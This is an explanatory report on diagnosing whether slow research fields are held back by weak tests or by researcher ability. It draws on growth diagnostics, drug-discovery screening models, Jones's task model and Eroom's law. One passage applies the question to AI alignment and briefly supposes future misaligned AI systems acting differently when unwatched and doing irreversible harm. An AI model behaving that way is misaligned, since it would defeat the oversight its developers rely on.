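# How to tell whether a research field is limited by validation or by researcher ability

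## What does it mean to say that validation or researcher ability limits a field?

Some research fields produce reliable new results every month, while others go decades without settling their central questions. People who fund or study science usually say a field is slow either because its researchers cannot find out quickly, cheaply and dependably whether their ideas are right, or because too few of them have ideas worth checking. Either problem could make a field slow, so telling which one it has takes other evidence.

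*Validation* is finding out whether an idea is right, by experiment, observation, proof or use. For example, an apple breeder may expect a cross between two varieties to taste better or keep longer, and validates the idea by growing the seedling for several years until it fruits. *Researcher ability* is the quality of individual researchers' ideas and judgements. For example, two epidemiologists may analyse the same hospital records with the same software, and one concludes that a drug saves lives while the other notices that doctors had withheld it from the sickest patients.

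A field's *binding constraint* is the input whose improvement would currently speed up the field most. Suppose a laboratory has forty purified proteins waiting for its only electron microscope, which is booked until spring. A second microscope would help a great deal, but another gifted postdoc would help little, because any new proteins would have to wait too. If instead the microscope is idle three days a week because nobody knows which protein to look at, the postdoc would help more.

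### What each limit consists of

Researcher ability differs from headcount, since a field can add staff and doctorates without improving its judgement or ideas. Development economists found a similar problem with schooling. Santos and Hani (2021), in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, note that average schooling in the developing world rose from two years in 1950 to seven in 2010. Yet in six of ten developing countries that other researchers examined, at least half of the young adults who had finished primary school could not read a few sentences without help. Santos and Hani therefore distinguish three problems: a shortage of skilled people, poor quality of skill, and misallocation, where skilled people exist but work somewhere else. A research field can have any of these problems, and the respective remedies are to train more people, to find or produce better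 ones, and to recruit from the fields that have them.

Validation has three parts. *Feedback latency* is the time from proposing an idea to learning whether it worked, which is years for the apple breeder and seconds for a programmer whose code either runs or crashes. *Cost* is the money and other resources each test uses, which for a particle physicist may include a share of the expense of a collider. *Predictive validity* is the correlation between a test's result and the outcome one cares about. At 1 the test tracks the outcome perfectly, and at 0 it predicts the outcome no better than a coin toss. A mouse experiment can be quick and cheap but have low validity, because a drug that shrinks tumours in mice may do nothing for patients. Researchers often give up some validity for speed by replacing a slow measurement with a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for an outcome they cannot measure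 directly. They can use a simple model of screening to calculate how much validity is worth giving up.

### Why the question matters for AI alignment

*Alignment* is making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend, including when nobody is watching. Researchers can change how an existing model learns and measure the effect on its behaviour within days, sometimes hours. But they worry most about *decisive systems*, future AI systems capable enough that, if misaligned, they could do irreversible harm before anyone could correct them. Nobody can safely test such a system by releasing it. Alignment research therefore has low latency on today's models but unknown predictive validity for decisive systems, and observers disagree about whether better tests or better researchers would help more.

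Whether validation or researcher ability limits a field determines where money and effort should go. If validation is the limit, funders should pay for better tests: better measurements of models, better stand-ins for future systems, and work on whether results from the stand-ins carry over to those systems. If ability is the limit, they should spend on finding and training exceptional researchers, and the case for raising human intelligence becomes stronger.

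### Growth diagnostics

Economists who advise poor countries have a method for finding what limits growth. Brazil and El Salvador carried out broad reforms in the 1990s but grew slowly, while the Dominican Republic reformed modestly and grew very fast for more than a decade. *Growth Diagnostics* (Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco, 2005) argues that the first two countries had removed many obstacles, but not necessarily the one that held growth back.

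In their model an economy has many distortions. Each distortion τ_j is a gap between what an activity is worth to society and what it is worth to the people who carry it out. A small change in one distortion alters welfare u as follows:

du/dτ_j = −λ_j + Σ_i λ_i · ∂(μ_i^s − μ_i^p)/∂τ_j

Here μ_i^s is the value society places on a little more of activity i, and μ_i^p is the value private agents place on it. The term λ_j is the direct gain from reducing distortion j slightly. The sum adds up the indirect effects through every other distorted activity, which can help or hurt. Since hardly anyone can work out these effects beforehand, the three economists recommend targeting the distortion with the largest λ, which they call the most binding constraint.

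λ is the constraint's *shadow price*, which is how much the outcome would improve if someone relaxed the constraint a little. A bigger obstacle doesn't necessarily have a higher shadow price. In *The Why and How of Growth Diagnostics*, Rodrik (2013) gives the example of a huge tax on the aircraft industry in a poor country, where abolishing the tax would change almost nothing. Similarly, shortening a ten-year test would change little if nobody in the field has a candidate worth testing.

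*Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice* (Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner, 2008) turned the idea into a working procedure, and *Diagnostics for Industrialisation* (Lippolis, 2022) lists its four tests. A constraint is likely to bind if its shadow price is high, if changes in it significantly change the outcome, if people are trying to get round it, and if those who need little of the constrained resource are more likely to thrive.

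The case for looking at prices comes from comparing Brazil with El Salvador. Both had low savings and little schooling, so a list of what each country lacked would have included the same two shortages. But Brazil in 1998 had a real overnight interest rate above 30 per cent, and foreign lenders charged it a premium of more than 12 percentage points. El Salvador paid some of the lowest rates in the region, and its banks had enough spare cash to lend to firms in neighbouring countries. Returns to schooling were close to the highest in Latin America in Brazil and below the regional average in El Salvador. Hausmann and colleagues concluded that a lack of schooling might be part of Brazil's problem but was not a main cause of El Salvador's. More graduates in El Salvador would mostly have lowered the return to a degree.

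El Salvador is also an example of the second test. Money sent home by emigrants rose sharply, giving the country a large new source of savings. Domestic saving fell by almost the same amount, and total investment did not noticeably change. If savings had been the constraint, investment should have risen.

The third sign is that firms try to get around the constraint. For example, they finance themselves internally when banks don't meet their needs, or enforce their own contracts when the courts don't. Hausmann illustrated the fourth sign with an example from the Sahara, which Hahn quotes in the World Bank blog post *Dani Rodrik on camels and economic growth*. The few animals that thrive there are mostly camels and hardly ever hippopotamuses, so an observer can guess that water is scarce without measuring it.

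### The four tests in a research field

These economists all wrote about countries. None of them proposed extending their work to research fields, as this report does below, and the extension has no track record.

| Test | If validation binds | If researcher ability binds |
|---|---|---|
| The scarce input commands a high price | Groups queue or pay heavily for instrument time, trial places and well-measured data | Employers outbid one another for a few people while instruments stand idle |
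| Relaxing it moves output | Results jump after a new instrument or dataset, with the same people in the field | Results rise when exceptional people arrive and fall when they leave, with the same tools |
| People try to get round it | Researchers build proxies, simulations and animal models | Laboratories break hard work into routines, automate it or borrow experts from other fields |
| Those who need little of it do best | Subfields whose ideas are easy to check pull ahead | Subfields that progress by routine work pull ahead of those that need new concepts |

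Prices are harder to interpret in science than in banking. Santos and Hani warn that an observed price is meaningless when interest-rate ceilings or subsidised electricity stop it from reflecting scarcity. Universities pay by salary scale, and a committee may allocate telescope time for free. The shadow price then has to be estimated from other evidence, such as the length of the queue or what researchers give up to reach the front.

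Pay is more informative when considered alongside unemployment. Santos and Hani argue that high returns to a degree suggest a shortage of skilled people if few graduates are jobless, but poor quality or misallocation if many are. A research field resembles the second case when institutes compete fiercely for a handful of people while hundreds of qualified applicants find no post. Such a field has plenty of qualified people but is short of ability, unless it simply lacks the money to hire.

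A shortage of validation can also look like a shortage of talent. Santos and Hani give the example of Chiapas, Mexico's poorest state, where workers had on average 2.2 fewer years of schooling than the average Mexican worker in 2010. Schooling explained only part of their low pay, because they also earned 35.8 per cent less than workers elsewhere in Mexico with the same schooling, experience, gender and ethnic origin, and adjusting for school quality did not explain that gap. Something about the place apparently lowered what a given person could earn. Able researchers in a field without working tests may likewise publish little, and an outsider who judges them by their publications will conclude that the field needs cleverer people.

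Interviews with leading researchers have a related bias. Rodrik used the camels to question surveys that ask successful firms about their problems, since those firms have learnt to cope. Hahn objected that a camel in a desert would still worry about water, and suggested separating what holds back existing firms from what stops new ones appearing. In a field with poor tests, the prominent people are those who do well without much feedback. They may still complain about the tests, but interviews with them leave out the people who left for a field with better ones.

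### The objection that everything binds

The best-known complaint about the method is that it rarely rules anything out. A post on the Inter-American Development Bank's blog, reprinted from the Asian Development Bank, observes that analysts can show almost every issue to be a major constraint in some context. Poor roads, missing skills, costly finance and bad governance turn up in every developing economy. Felipe and Usui (2008), in *Rethinking the Growth Diagnostics Approach*, warned that using the method indiscriminately could lead to misguided conclusions. Cheston, Cunningham and colleagues, who are close to the method, concede part of this in *Finance as the Binding Constraint to Growth*, reporting from more than a decade of practice that a finance constraint is often harder to disprove than to prove. The same error is easy to make about research fields, because nearly every laboratory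 head wants better instruments and says that good people are hard to find.

A constraint binds only in comparison with others. Santos and Hani hold that human capital becomes the binding constraint when it is scarcer than the inputs that must go with it, so studying skills alone cannot establish the diagnosis. The final step in *Why do we need diagnostics?*, from the consultancy Oxford Policy Management, is to compare shadow prices across all the candidate constraints. This is the right standard, but it is hard to meet in research because days of latency and units of ability have no common measure. The only fair comparison is between the extra results that a given sum would buy if spent on tests and if spent on people, and figures for this seldom exist.

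What remains is to look for signs that would differ between the two cases. Lippolis explains that the 2008 procedure rests on Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. For two rival diagnoses it reads:

odds after the sign = odds before × P(sign if validation binds) / P(sign if ability binds)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers complain about a lack of talent in nine out of ten fields, whether validation or ability limits them. The ratio is then 0.9/0.9, or 1, so the complaint doesn't help tell the two apart. Suppose also that expensive instruments stand idle in one in ten validation-limited fields and five in ten ability-limited ones. Finding idle instruments then multiplies the odds that ability is the limit by five. Lippolis reports that the economist Avinash Dixit wanted academics to compile such probabilities for countries. Without them, analysts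 have to estimate the ratios themselves, and two careful people may judge them differently. Rodrik grants that one can never be sure of having found the right constraint. He thinks the method still helps because anyone who recommends a remedy has to say which constraint they think binds and what evidence they have for it.

Two other criticisms in Lippolis's review matter more for research than the question of certainty. Aghion and Durlauf pointed out that the framework cannot handle a factor when both supply and demand for it are low. A field with very poor tests may attract few able people and also give them little to do, in which case ability is scarce but its price stays low. Rodriguez asked why a government should remove one constraint when it could halve two. A research funder faces the same choice, and splitting the money may be better where tests and able people are of little use without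 each other.

A diagnosis of what limits a field can also become outdated. The Dominican Republic's long expansion ended in a banking crisis in 2002, which Hausmann and colleagues interpreted as a sign that weak institutions, tolerable at first, had become more harmful as the economy grew. Similarly, a field that gets the test it needed may run out of good ideas to test within a few years.

### Explanations that are neither limit

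Sometimes a field slows because its remaining problems are harder. Researchers tend to get the easier results first, and later ones take more work, even for equally able researchers with tests that are as good or better. The rising cost of new drugs is a familiar example, and commentators have blamed it on hard problems, bad tests and many other things. Even when harder problems explain why a field slowed, either better tests or better researchers could do more to speed it up again.

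A lack of funding tends to cause shortages of both validation and researcher ability. Laboratories cannot afford to buy new instruments or pay the salaries needed, so equipment ages and qualified applicants go elsewhere. A field limited by funding can be distinguished by how quickly unrestricted money produces results, since the ideas, methods and people were already available.

Institutions, meaning grant panels, journals, hiring rules and regulation, govern how researchers use the ability and tests they have. Santos and Hani describe countries where talented young people queue for government jobs, or where licensing rules keep people out of an occupation, so that firms lack skills the country possesses. The equivalent in science is a capable group that avoids an important question because a tenure committee will not wait for the answer. Researchers also have little incentive to do careful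 replications, which help the whole field but do little for their own careers. Where institutions limit a field, changing the rules should raise output without new instruments or people.

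## How much would better tests or abler researchers speed a field up?

A funder deciding between better tests and better researchers needs at least a rough idea of how much each would speed up the field, and two simple models help. A screening model treats research as picking the best of many ideas with an imperfect test, while a task model treats it as completing every job on a list. Both leave out a lot, and they lead to different conclusions about whether a clever researcher can make up for a poor test.

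### Picking the best of many candidates

Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, built a screening model to explain why new drugs became much more expensive to develop while laboratory tools got faster. They think it also fits other searches for a few good candidates among many. In their model, each candidate has a true quality, which researchers learn only from the final outcome, and a score on a cheaper test. Both follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, and the correlation between them is the test's predictive validity, r.

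In the simplest case, a team tests N candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. Let the average candidate have quality 0 and measure everything in standard deviations. A candidate that scores y has an expected true quality of only r·y, because part of any high score is luck. If e_N is the average value of the highest of N draws from a standard normal distribution, then:

expected quality of the chosen candidate = r · e_N

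The value of e_N grows slowly, from 1.54 for ten candidates to 2.51 for 100 and 3.85 for 10,000. With r = 0.4, the best-scoring of 100 candidates is on average 1.00 standard deviations better than a random one, and the best-scoring of 10,000 is 1.54 better. Raising r to 0.6 increases the average for 100 candidates to 1.50, about the same improvement as testing a hundred times as many candidates.

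Abler researchers would presumably start with better candidates. Suppose their ideas are on average half a standard deviation better, which puts their typical idea ahead of 69 per cent of the old ones. If we call this improvement m, the expected quality becomes m + r·e_N.

| Change | r | N | m | Expected quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 100 | 0 | 1.00 |
| A hundred times as many candidates | 0.4 | 10,000 | 0 | 1.54 |
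| A better test | 0.6 | 100 | 0 | 1.50 |
| Better ideas | 0.4 | 100 | 0.5 | 1.50 |
| A better test and better ideas | 0.6 | 100 | 0.5 | 2.00 |

Here raising ability by half a standard deviation helps as much as raising validity by 0.2, though the calculation doesn't show which is easier to obtain. The equivalence depends on how many ideas the field can try. Improving the test from 0.4 to 0.6 adds 0.77 with 10,000 candidates but only 0.31 with ten, whereas better ideas add 0.5 in both cases. Better tests therefore help more than better ideas when candidates are plentiful, as molecules are for a chemist, and less when a single attempt takes years of someone's career. If r is 0, the team is choosing at random, so trying more candidates doesn't help and only the average quality of the ideas matters.

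### When few candidates are any good

Scannell and Bosley mostly studied a stricter version of the problem, where a candidate succeeds only if its true quality exceeds a threshold, and the team carries forward only candidates that score above another threshold on the test. They calculated what share of the selected candidates were real successes. Over much of the range they examined, changing r by 0.1 affected this share more than changing the number of candidates tenfold, and they argue that a 0.1 change in r can sometimes offset a hundredfold change in the number of candidates. With a very weak test, screening thousands of times more candidates achieved almost nothing.

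They suspect that most people in drug discovery would dismiss a difference of 0.1 in validity as noise, if they could measure it at all. Managers tend to track how many compounds a laboratory screened last month instead, because that is much easier to count. A field can therefore do much more work without getting better at finding what its researchers are looking for.

Several mediocre tests in a row can't easily replace one good one. In one of the paper's examples, a tenth of the candidates are good enough and each test passes the top tenth. A single test with a validity of 0.9 finds one success for every 14 candidates. Three tests in a row with a validity of 0.6 find one for every 70, because each test wrongly rejects some good candidates and a smaller share of those that pass are real successes. The paper often gets similar results when it repeats the analysis with other distributions.

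Ability also matters more when successes are rare. Scannell and Bosley acknowledge that it is important to start with the right candidates, but they don't model how researchers come up with them. Their equations still show where the candidates' quality enters. At every stage of a project:

odds that a surviving candidate is good = odds before the stage × (share of good candidates that pass / share of bad candidates that pass)

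Doubling the starting odds has the same effect on the final odds as doubling the ratio in brackets at any one stage. If quality follows a normal distribution, raising the average by half a standard deviation roughly doubles the number of good candidates when one in ten was already good enough, and multiplies it by about eight when only one in 100,000 was. A low success rate is therefore poor evidence that validation rather than ability is the limit, since a small improvement in either can make a large difference.

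How much a better test helps also depends on how good the existing one is. Mellnik and Scannell (2025), in *Tripartite models for estimating the value of drug candidates and decision tools*, give an example of a drug trial in which raising validity from 0.1 to 0.2 increased the chance of a profitable drug by 18 per cent in relative terms, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 increased the chance by only 1.5 per cent. In this example, 39 per cent of candidates pass the trial, but only about 2 per cent are good enough to be profitable. Even if the test were perfect, at most 6 per cent of the drugs that passed would be profitable at that pass rate. To do better, the company would have to make the trial harder to pass or start with better candidates.

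The pass rate in that example stays at 39 per cent however valid the trial is, so a field can't judge its tests by how many ideas pass them. Agreement between tests can also mislead. As Scannell and Bosley explain, drug developers usually check a test against the next test in the process, because the final outcome is known only years later and only for a few candidates. An experiment on cells may predict results in mice very well but be useless for predicting results in patients.

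### Marginal returns to intelligence

The screening model leaves out time, money and the other work that research involves. Economists deal with several inputs at once by considering the marginal return to each, which is much like the shadow price of a constraint. Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, uses the phrase "marginal returns to intelligence" in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He thinks people should work out what would hold research back if intelligence were abundant.

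His own list has five limits. Cells and animals grow at a fixed pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Data may be scarce, as in particle physics, where theorists have plenty of ideas but too few accelerator results to choose between them. Some systems are chaotic, so even a far more intelligent observer could predict them only slightly further ahead. Laws, habits and governments restrict what researchers can do. The laws of physics also restrict them.

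The first two items are failures of validation, since tests are slow in the first and no usable test exists in the second. The third resembles a field whose remaining problems are simply hard, and the fourth concerns institutions. Commentators disagree about how much each matters. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), a post on an economics blog, agrees with much of the essay but treats human failings and institutional and legal constraints as tighter limits, and so expects slower progress.

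Amodei nevertheless thinks ability matters a lot in biology. He guesses that having many more talented, creative researchers could make major discoveries at least ten times as frequent, and gives three reasons. A tiny number of people make most of these discoveries, often the same people again and again. Many discoveries could have come much earlier. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Successful projects also often began as small efforts that few people thought promising.

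These signs are sensible to look for, but none is decisive. People who make repeated discoveries may also have the best-equipped laboratories, and an idea that seems overdue in hindsight may have been one of hundreds that looked equally good at the time. The essay relies on examples and its author's experience as a biologist rather than a systematic count. In his optimistic view, AI might compress 50 to 100 years of biology into five to ten, but he is very sceptical of getting 100 years' progress in one year, because experiments take time and researchers have to repeat some of them.

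### Research as a set of tasks

Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, turned the idea of marginal returns to intelligence into a formal model. He divides research into many tasks, such as framing a question, building equipment, running an experiment and analysing the results. If q(j) is the output of task j, then:

rate of progress ∝ [∫ q(j)^θ dj]^(1/θ), with θ < 0

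This is a kind of average, and the bottleneck parameter θ determines how much the weakest tasks drag it down. At θ = 1 it would be the ordinary average, in which strength in one task fully makes up for weakness in another. At θ = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which low values dominate, and as θ falls toward negative infinity, progress comes to depend only on the weakest task. If two equally important tasks each start with an output of 1 and one improves without limit, the ordinary average also grows without limit, but the harmonic mean never exceeds 2.

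In the model, a laboratory divides a fixed budget between people and machines, where "machines" covers everything from computers to telescopes. It spends the money so as to make progress as fast as possible. Jones then works out what happens if machines become k times as productive. If the tasks they perform take a share s of the budget:

speed-up = [1 − s + s · k^(−b)]^(−1/b), where b = θ/(θ − 1)

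At θ = −1, b is one half. As k grows without limit, k^(−b) approaches zero and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − s)². In official figures for the United States and other rich countries, labour accounts for about two-thirds of research spending and everything else for one-third. Unlimited productivity in all non-labour tasks would therefore multiply the rate of progress by (3/2)², or 2.25. If AI could improve only half of those tasks, because the rest depend on buildings, materials and instruments, the multiplier would be 1.44.

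These results are for machines, but the formula also applies to people, because the model divides wages by ability just as it divides a machine's price by its productivity. For people, s is the share of the budget spent on them, and k is 2 if their ability doubles while their pay stays the same. At θ = −1, this doubling speeds up a field by about 54 per cent if it spends two-thirds of its budget on people, but by 6 per cent if it spends a tenth.

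The model also explains why returns to ability differ so much between fields. Nearly all the work in pure mathematics or software design is thinking, so Jones expects that a superintelligent AI could speed up progress there enormously. Experiments account for much more of the work in drug development and particle physics, so the gains there could be modest. If a field spends nine-tenths of its budget on tests, doubling the productivity of testing would speed it up by 84 per cent, while doubling the ability of its researchers would speed it up by 6 per cent.

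### Amdahl's law and the value of θ

Amdahl's law in computer science is a special case of this arithmetic. If part of a program takes up a share s of the running time, making that part k times as fast speeds up the whole program by a factor of 1/(1 − s + s/k). Jones points out that this is a harmonic mean, so it corresponds to θ = −1. But the speed-ups are smaller than in his model, where a laboratory can move money from tasks that have become easy to those still holding it back. If grant rules fix the budget for each task, Amdahl's law applies instead.

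| Share of budget spent on people | Ability doubles, budget can move | Ability doubles, budget fixed | Unlimited ability, budget can move | Unlimited ability, budget fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds | 1.54 | 1.50 | 9.00 | 3.00 |
| One-third | 1.23 | 1.20 | 2.25 | 1.50 |
| One-tenth | 1.06 | 1.05 | 1.23 | 1.11 |

Freedom to move the budget and the value of θ both matter little when ability doubles, but a great deal when it becomes unlimited. If people take two-thirds of the budget, doubling ability speeds the field up by between 50 and 59 per cent for any θ below zero, while unlimited ability could speed it up by anything from threefold to an enormous amount. The effect of a small improvement doesn't depend on θ, and a 1 per cent rise in ability speeds progress up by s per cent. Anyone considering a modest rise in researchers' ability therefore needs a good estimate of how much of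 the work depends on ability, but a poor estimate of θ is enough.

The main evidence on θ comes from Ahmadpoor and Jones (2019), in *Decoding team and individual impact in science and invention*. They compared the impact of teams' joint work with measures of the members' individual achievements, and estimated which kind of average best predicted the team's result. If two co-authors have individual scores of 4 and 1, their ordinary average is 2.5, but their harmonic mean is 1.6. If joint papers tend to do about as well as the harmonic mean predicts, the weaker partner is holding the team back. Ahmadpoor and Jones estimated θ separately for hundreds of scientific and technical fields. It was below zero in all of them and about −1 in the median field.

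This supports the general idea of bottlenecks in research, but it doesn't measure how ideas combine with tests. Jones notes that the estimates rely on differences between people rather than between machines. How productive a strong theorist is when paired with a weak one may be a poor guide to how productive a strong theorist is with a slow telescope. Jones suggests experiments that directly vary the inputs to particular research tasks. Meanwhile, he offers rougher checks, such as whether a single failed step ruins the whole project, or whether progress speeds up sharply when one important task becomes vastly easier.

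### What the budget leaves out

The 54 per cent figure assumes that abler researchers cost no more. If a researcher who is twice as good also costs twice as much, the field gets no more progress for its money. Outbidding other employers for talent may therefore achieve little. Better training or a general rise in human ability could do more, provided salaries didn't rise to match.

It also assumes that ability improves all human tasks equally. Jones gives research labour the same productivity in every task to keep the model simple, but a brilliant immunologist doesn't feed mice or fill in safety forms much faster than anyone else. If ability matters for only half of what a field spends on people, the relevant share falls from two-thirds to one-third, and doubling ability speeds progress up by 23 per cent instead of 54. Jones's results for AI also depend heavily on how many tasks improve.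 Even an infinitely productive AI could at most quadruple progress if it did a quarter of the research tasks humans do now, but could multiply it by as much as 225 if it did 90 per cent of them.

A more serious omission is waiting time, which often costs very little. An apple breeder may spend most of her budget on salaries, including her own, while her seedlings take years to fruit. A cleverer breeder would still have to wait for the trees, so judging by the budget overstates how much ability would speed up her field. For a slow field, it makes more sense to use Amdahl's law with shares of calendar time.

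A project that needs ten year-long tests, one after another, with three months of thinking before each, would take 12.5 years. Thinking takes up a fifth of that time, so researchers who thought twice as fast would finish only 15 months sooner. Researchers whose guesses were good enough to need only five tests would finish in half the time. In fields where tests are slow, then, ability helps mainly if it reduces the number of tests, and that depends on how well researchers can judge an idea before testing it.

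### Judgement as a kind of test

Scannell and Bosley define predictive validity broadly enough to include the "gut feelings" of an expert chemist. Any method of ranking candidates has some correlation with their true quality, whether it uses a machine or a person's opinion. Researchers can therefore improve a weak test by combining it with their own judgement. If the test has validity r₁, the judgement has validity r₂ and their errors are unrelated, the best combination of the two has a validity R, where:

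R²/(1 − R²) = r₁²/(1 − r₁²) + r₂²/(1 − r₂²)

Adding a judgement with a validity of 0.5 to a test with a validity of 0.4 gives a combined validity of 0.59. This raises the expected quality of the best of 100 candidates from 1.00 to 1.47, almost as much as the better test in the first table did. If the test already has a validity of 0.9, adding the same judgement raises the expected quality by only about 0.02. Ability and validation are substitutes in this respect, because each is most valuable where the other is poor.

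The calculation is too optimistic if researchers make the same mistakes as their tests. People who learnt what a promising drug looks like from years of misleading mouse experiments may favour the same candidates that do well in mice. If their judgement correlates with the test at 0.6, the combined validity of the two falls from 0.59 to 0.52, barely better than judgement alone. Scannell and Bosley calculated that when both tests have a fixed pass mark, adding a second test can even lower the share of real successes among the selected candidates, if it closely tracks the first test but only weakly tracks the real outcome. They still advise experienced scientists to rely more on their own sense of which tests are valid, even if that means screening a tenth as many candidates, but they do not measure how good that sense is.

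Jones's tasks, by contrast, are complements: improving one makes improving the others more worthwhile. If any significant group of tasks produces nothing, so does the whole project. This seems to contradict the screening model, in which good ideas still help when the test is worthless, mainly because success means something different in each model. In the screening model, it is the true quality of the chosen candidate, even if nobody ever learns what that is. A physicist might guess correctly that a certain particle exists, but if no accelerator can produce it, her colleagues have no good reason to prefer her theory to its rivals. They can't safely build on it, so the field has hardly advanced.

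Which model fits better depends on what a field needs from its results. Ability can partly replace validation when a good choice is enough, but much less so when people need to know beforehand that the choice is good. A cook who invents a good dish on instinct has succeeded as soon as people enjoy eating it, but an engineer who designs a safe bridge on instinct still has to show that it is safe before anyone should drive across it.

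Neither model accounts for able researchers creating better tests. Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around many of its limits over time, for example through laboratory methods that replace animal experiments. Many of the biological discoveries he most admires are tools for measuring or altering living things, such as new microscopes and genome sequencing. Scannell and Bosley suggest that drug research may be limited mainly by how quickly people create valid tests. If so, a shortage of good tests might partly reflect a shortage of people able to devise them, or a lack of reward for doing so. Scannell and Bosley note that the drug industry can secure valuable intellectual property in a new molecule relatively easily, while the public might gain more from a better way to predict which molecules will work.

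## What do slow, costly or unreliable tests reveal about a field?

An outsider can usually find out how long a field's tests take and roughly what they cost. How well the tests predict what researchers care about often matters more, but is much harder to find out. Drug discovery is the best-documented example. Its laboratory tools became thousands of times cheaper, while each new drug became about a hundred times more expensive.

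### Latency and learning cycles

An analyst can measure feedback latency by recording when each idea in a sample was proposed, for example in a grant application, and when a result settled it. The sample should include ideas that are still unsettled. Leaving them out makes the field look faster than it is, because slow tests are more likely to be unfinished.

An estimate of how long a test takes also has to include the wait for the result that matters. Cancer researchers often measure tumour growth in mice over about 35 days, according to *Predictive validity in drug discovery* (Scannell, Bosley and colleagues, 2022), but they may wait years to learn whether a drug helps patients. Alignment researchers are in a similar position when they get an answer about a current model within days but need one about future models.

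If each test builds on the result of the one before, then:

number of learning cycles = time available / latency

In a 30-year career, a researcher could run about 313 mouse experiments of 35 days each, one after another. An apple breeder whose seedlings take six years to fruit could grow five generations in that time. Drugs take 10 to 15 years to develop, according to the review *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*, so a drug developer could follow only two or three from start to finish, one after another.

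If each cycle removes a tenth of the remaining faults in a design, 59 per cent remain after five cycles and 35 per cent after ten. Hiring more breeders would let the field grow more trees at once but wouldn't add generations.

### Cost per test and cost per success

The cost of a test is usually in somebody's budget. People more often quote the cost of a success, which also depends on how often candidates fail:

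cost per success = cost per candidate tested / share of candidates that succeed

If trials cost £50 million per candidate and one candidate in ten succeeds, each success costs £500 million. If one in five succeeds, each success costs £250 million, although the trials cost the same. The same review reports that only about 10 per cent of drugs entering human trials win approval, and that failures account for about three-quarters of development costs. A high cost per success may therefore mean that the final test is expensive, that earlier tests let too many bad candidates through, or that few candidates were good to begin with.

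Estimates of the total cost of developing a drug vary widely. *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)* compares two well-known estimates. Wouters and colleagues used public data on 63 drugs, mostly from small and medium-sized companies, and found a median cost of $985 million. DiMasi and colleagues used confidential data on 106 products from ten large companies and found a mean of about $2.8 billion.

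### Measuring predictive validity

A test's predictive validity is the correlation between candidates' test scores and their eventual effects in patients. Companies don't give patients the compounds that did badly in the laboratory, so, as Scannell and colleagues point out, nobody learns which of the rejected compounds would have worked.

Testing only the most promising compounds in patients also distorts the correlation between test scores and patient outcomes. Suppose the correlation is 0.5 across all candidates, and a company takes only the top-scoring 1 per cent into trials. If scores and outcomes follow normal distributions, the correlation among those few will be only about 0.18. The company could wrongly conclude that its test was nearly worthless, and it would need about 250 completed trials to have a good chance of distinguishing that correlation from zero.

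Researchers have some cheaper ways to check a test's validity. They can run the test twice. If its errors are independent each time, its validity can't exceed the square root of the correlation between the two sets of results, so a test whose results correlate at 0.6 has a validity of at most 0.77. Scannell and colleagues remark that some laboratory tests have a correlation below 0.7 when repeated. Researchers can also try a test on drugs whose effects in people they already know.

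Researchers can also score how closely an animal model resembles the human disease. One framework that Scannell and colleagues recommend covers eight areas, including genetics, biochemistry and response to known drugs. Adapting it to Alzheimer's disease would take an expert several weeks, and scoring each rodent model would take another week or two. This would cost far less than a failed trial, but resemblance is only indirect evidence that a model predicts well.

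Poor measurements in patients lower validity too. The second part of Drug Target Review's *The predictive validity crisis* tells a story it calls apocryphal about a trial that judged a neurological drug by how far patients could walk in six minutes. Patients who came early could park near the clinic, while latecomers had already walked 500 metres, so the results seemed to depend on the time of day and no laboratory test could have predicted them well.

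### Trading validity for speed

The screening model in the previous section can include latency if a team works in rounds. In each round it tests N variants of its best candidate so far, keeps the highest scorer and starts again from there. If the variants differ from one another by about the same amount each time, then:

average improvement per year = r · e_N / L

As before, r is the test's validity and e_N rises slowly with the number of variants. L is the latency in years. Plant and animal breeders use much the same formula to plan their programmes.

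| Change | r | N | L | Improvement per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 100 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Tests cost half as much, so the team runs twice as many | 0.4 | 200 | 2 | 0.55 |
| Tests take half as long | 0.4 | 100 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Tests are twice as valid | 0.8 | 100 | 2 | 1.00 |

Halving the price of a test helps much less than halving its latency or doubling its validity. A proxy that is half as valid but four times as fast would double the rate of improvement, so it can make sense to replace a slow test with a rough, quick one. But this assumes that the proxy's errors differ from round to round. If it rewards the same wrong feature every time, the team will get better at producing that feature.

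### Eroom's law

In *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency*, Scannell, Blanckley and colleagues (2012) found that the number of new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950. They called this Eroom's law, "Moore" spelled backwards, after Moore's law on the rapid improvement of computer chips. Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?, Part 2* treats the paper as relevant to science as a whole.

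Over sixty years, 6.7 halvings amount to a fall of about a hundredfold. Scannell's *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* gives the same figure for 1950 to 2010. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved around 20 to 30 drugs a year until about 2010, so the fall came from companies spending far more on each drug, not from fewer approvals.

Over the same period, DNA sequencing became about ten billion times more efficient, and X-ray crystallography, which reveals the shapes of molecules, became about ten thousand times more efficient, according to Scannell and Singh's *The predictive validity crisis* (2025). The number of drugs in development also grew, from 5,995 in 2001 to 23,875 in 2025, according to GxP News' *Pharma R&D pipeline hits plateau after decades of growth, Citeline report finds* (2026). These figures suggest that the main problem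 was neither the price of early tests nor a lack of drugs to test, although they don't show how good those drugs were.

### The recovery since 2010

The decline stopped around 2010. The US Congressional Budget Office's *Research and Development in the Pharmaceutical Industry* found that drug approvals in 2010–2019 were 60 per cent higher than in the previous decade. The FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026) lists 46 novel drugs approved in 2025, close to the average of about 47 a year since 2016.

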